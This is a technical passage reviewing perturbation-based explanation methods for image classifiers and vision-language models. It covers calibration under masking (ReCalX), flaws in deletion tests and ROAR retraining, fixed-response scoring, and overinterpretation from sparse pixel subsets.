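Masking can also distort a model's confidence without changing its answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how well calibrated image classifiers are when parts of the picture are hidden.

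Poor calibration provably makes features seem less informative than they are. A set of features can be scored by showing the model only those features and measuring how much they reduce its average loss on the correct labels. Apart from a term for the fully hidden baseline, this score equals the information that the model's outputs carry about the label, minus the calibration error. If the outputs carry 0.8 units of information and the calibration error is 0.4, the score, ignoring the baseline term, is 0.4, half of the information the outputs carry.

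A second theorem, about single heatmaps, promises less than it appears to. It bounds the mean squared difference between a heatmap and the one a perfectly calibrated model would produce by

2 · (largest calibration error) + √(8 · ln(1/δ)),

with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the square root alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two sets of them can never have a mean squared difference above 4. The bound therefore excludes nothing at that level, and the case for calibrating single heatmaps rests on the experiments.

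The remedy, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher T makes the model less confident. ReCalX learns a separate T for each of several masking levels, using 200 images with ten random masks each per level. These are the largest calibration errors at any masking level, for ImageNet networks with black fill:

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on clean images | ReCalX |
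|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

For the transformer, the single temperature worsened calibration on masked photographs, so good calibration on ordinary photographs does not carry over to masked ones. After ReCalX, heatmaps made by hiding one region at a time also changed less when Decker and colleagues altered the input very slightly, on all four networks they tested.

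Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which class comes first. ReCalX therefore respects the original model's answers better than MCal does, but for the same reason it cannot turn a wrong "healthy" back into "tumor". The order of the patches can still change, as this example with three classes shows:

| Hidden patch | Logits for bird, cat and dog | Probability of bird, T = 1 | Probability of bird, T = 5 |
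|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| B | 2, 1, 1 | 0.576 | 0.379 |

A looks more important at T = 1 because hiding it leaves the lower probability, but at T = 5 hiding B does, so B looks more important. Using the logit of "bird" as the score would avoid such reversals between masks of the same level, because dividing by T shrinks all of those logits by the same factor.

### Deletion tests repeat the problem

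A deletion curve tests a heatmap by hiding the pixels the heatmap ranks highest, so both depend on the same kind of altered picture. Suppose a black square disturbs a network most when it covers a bright area, whatever the area shows. The occlusion heatmap will mark the bright areas, and the deletion curve will fall steeply when those areas are hidden. The test then seems to confirm the heatmap because both contain the same error. Insertion curves can have the same problem, because they start from a picture that is entirely hidden or blurred.

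Jain and colleagues show how little such a test can reveal. They hid the top patches from four rankings: LIME for the network under test, LIME for a copy trained from a different random start, LIME for the other architecture, and a random order. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own ranking had the largest effect, the copy's ranking came second, and the other two had little effect.

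In the same test on ResNet-50, masks learned with the 2017 method did no better than random. Either the masks or the test could be at fault. These masks also used a black fill and a 14 × 14 grid instead of the 2017 paper's blur and finer grid, so the result is weak evidence against the original method. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches hidden and repeated the LIME comparison, the four rankings became distinguishable. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the network's reaction to black patches.

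### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test in which the masked pictures are no longer unusual. It is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
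3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better heatmap.

A small artificial dataset shows why the retraining matters. It has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made this order look informative. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

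ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.68% on intact ImageNet pictures. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the drop came from testing the original network on a kind of picture it had not been trained on.

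Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 versions of gradient-based heatmaps on three datasets, training five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking. Only two ways of combining many noisy heatmaps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat it. The tests did not include occlusion heatmaps or learned masks.

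The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a network recognises birds only by their heads, and a heatmap correctly marks the head. A new network trained on pictures with the heads removed learns to use the wings instead, and is almost as accurate as the original. ROAR then gives the correct heatmap a low score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset, rather than those of one particular model.

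This limits what Decker and colleagues can conclude from their own use of the test. On a dataset of electricity prices, removing the three features ranked most important and retraining raised the loss by 24% with the original ranking and by 33% with ReCalX's. ReCalX is therefore better here at finding features whose removal hurts a retrained model, but this doesn't establish whether it is better at finding the features the original model used.

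A second weakness is that the shape of the hole can reveal what was removed. If a heatmap follows a bird's outline exactly, every bird picture gets a bird-shaped grey hole, and the new network can learn to recognise birds by the hole's shape. A blurrier heatmap leaves a shapeless hole and might score better. This may partly explain the persistent blurriness bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports in ROAR and in a later variant, ROAD.

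### Scoring a fixed response

Retraining is rarely practical for large models that answer questions about pictures, so researchers have adapted the deletion test instead. Such a model may write a different sentence when part of the picture is missing, and two different sentences are hard to compare. Recent studies therefore generate a response once, keep it fixed, and measure how the probability the model assigns to it changes as they alter the picture.

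*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for single words. It keeps the original caption instead of having the model write a new one for the altered picture. If the caption is "a man holding an umbrella", the score for "umbrella" is its log-probability after "a man holding an", given the altered picture.

They report results for removing or restoring the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the picture, because with larger masks the score may depend more on the strange input than on the missing evidence. On Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, they compared their own heatmaps, called ERCR, with two earlier kinds:

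| Method | Drop after removing 10% | Drop after removing 30% | Gain after restoring 10% | Gain after restoring 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.871 | 1.964 | 1.786 | 2.736 |
| TAM | 0.942 | 2.182 | 2.000 | 2.792 |
| ERCR | 1.205 | 2.403 | 2.209 | 2.825 |

A drop of 2.403 in log-probability means the word became about eleven times less probable. ERCR leads in every column, and its relative lead is largest when the change is smallest.

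The 30% limit keeps most of the picture visible only in the deletion half of the test. Restoring 10% of a picture to a blank background leaves 90% of it hidden, which the limit was meant to avoid. The deletion columns are therefore more trustworthy. Even these results depend on the fill, since Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 made unrelated predictions with only a quarter of the picture hidden.

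Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, score a model's whole response, including the reasoning before its answer. They use the geometric mean of all the token probabilities so that long responses don't score lower just because they are long. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is the cube root of 0.045, or about 0.36. The paper summarises each complete deletion and insertion curve by the area under it, so its results also include heavily masked inputs.

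Keeping the response fixed makes the runs comparable, but it can understate the picture's role, because the model can often predict later words from earlier ones. The score also measures only how well the old response still fits, so it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. Letting the model write a new answer for a few of the masked pictures would show whether the answer changes.

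### Confident answers from a few scattered pixels

In the brain scan, masking made the model lose the correct answer even though the evidence was still visible. By contrast, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports networks that stay confident when a person can see no evidence. The experiments mainly used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

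For each photograph, they looked for a small set of pixels that keeps the class probability at 99% or more when all the other pixels are replaced with the average colour. The search hides pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the probability least. It then restores them in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches 99%. On average, the resulting set contained less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, and looks to a person like a few coloured dots.

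Keeping only the best 5% of each picture's pixels left the networks about as accurate as on the full pictures and slightly more confident, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and attribute it to the networks and their training data. The pixels are unaltered parts of real photographs, and new networks trained only on such subsets lost little accuracy on the matching test subsets. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain genuine statistical patterns, which a network can learn instead of the shape of a horse or a ship.

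The retraining result is weaker than it looks, because the original network determined which pixels were kept. If it tends to keep one arrangement of pixels for ships and another for horses, a new network can learn the arrangements without using the colours, much as it could learn the bird-shaped holes in ROAR. Training a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted white, would test this. The 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues reached with a random tenth of the pixels is cleaner evidence that scattered pixels carry information, since a random choice of pixels doesn't depend on the class.

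Another result from Carter and colleagues suggests that the subsets depend heavily on the individual network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with 25.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns in the data are good enough to learn. The result could also arise if the search finds pixels that happen to raise one network's output when the rest of the image is blank, much as learned masks can exploit artefacts.

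The explanation is correct in the narrow sense that these pixels are enough for this network with this fill. The network is also at fault, since it should not assign 99% confidence to any prediction when 95% of the picture is missing. But neither fact shows that the network relied on those dots when it classified the whole photograph. Hiding only the dots would test that more directly. If the prediction stayed the same, the dots would be sufficient but not necessary, and the network might still be using the horse.
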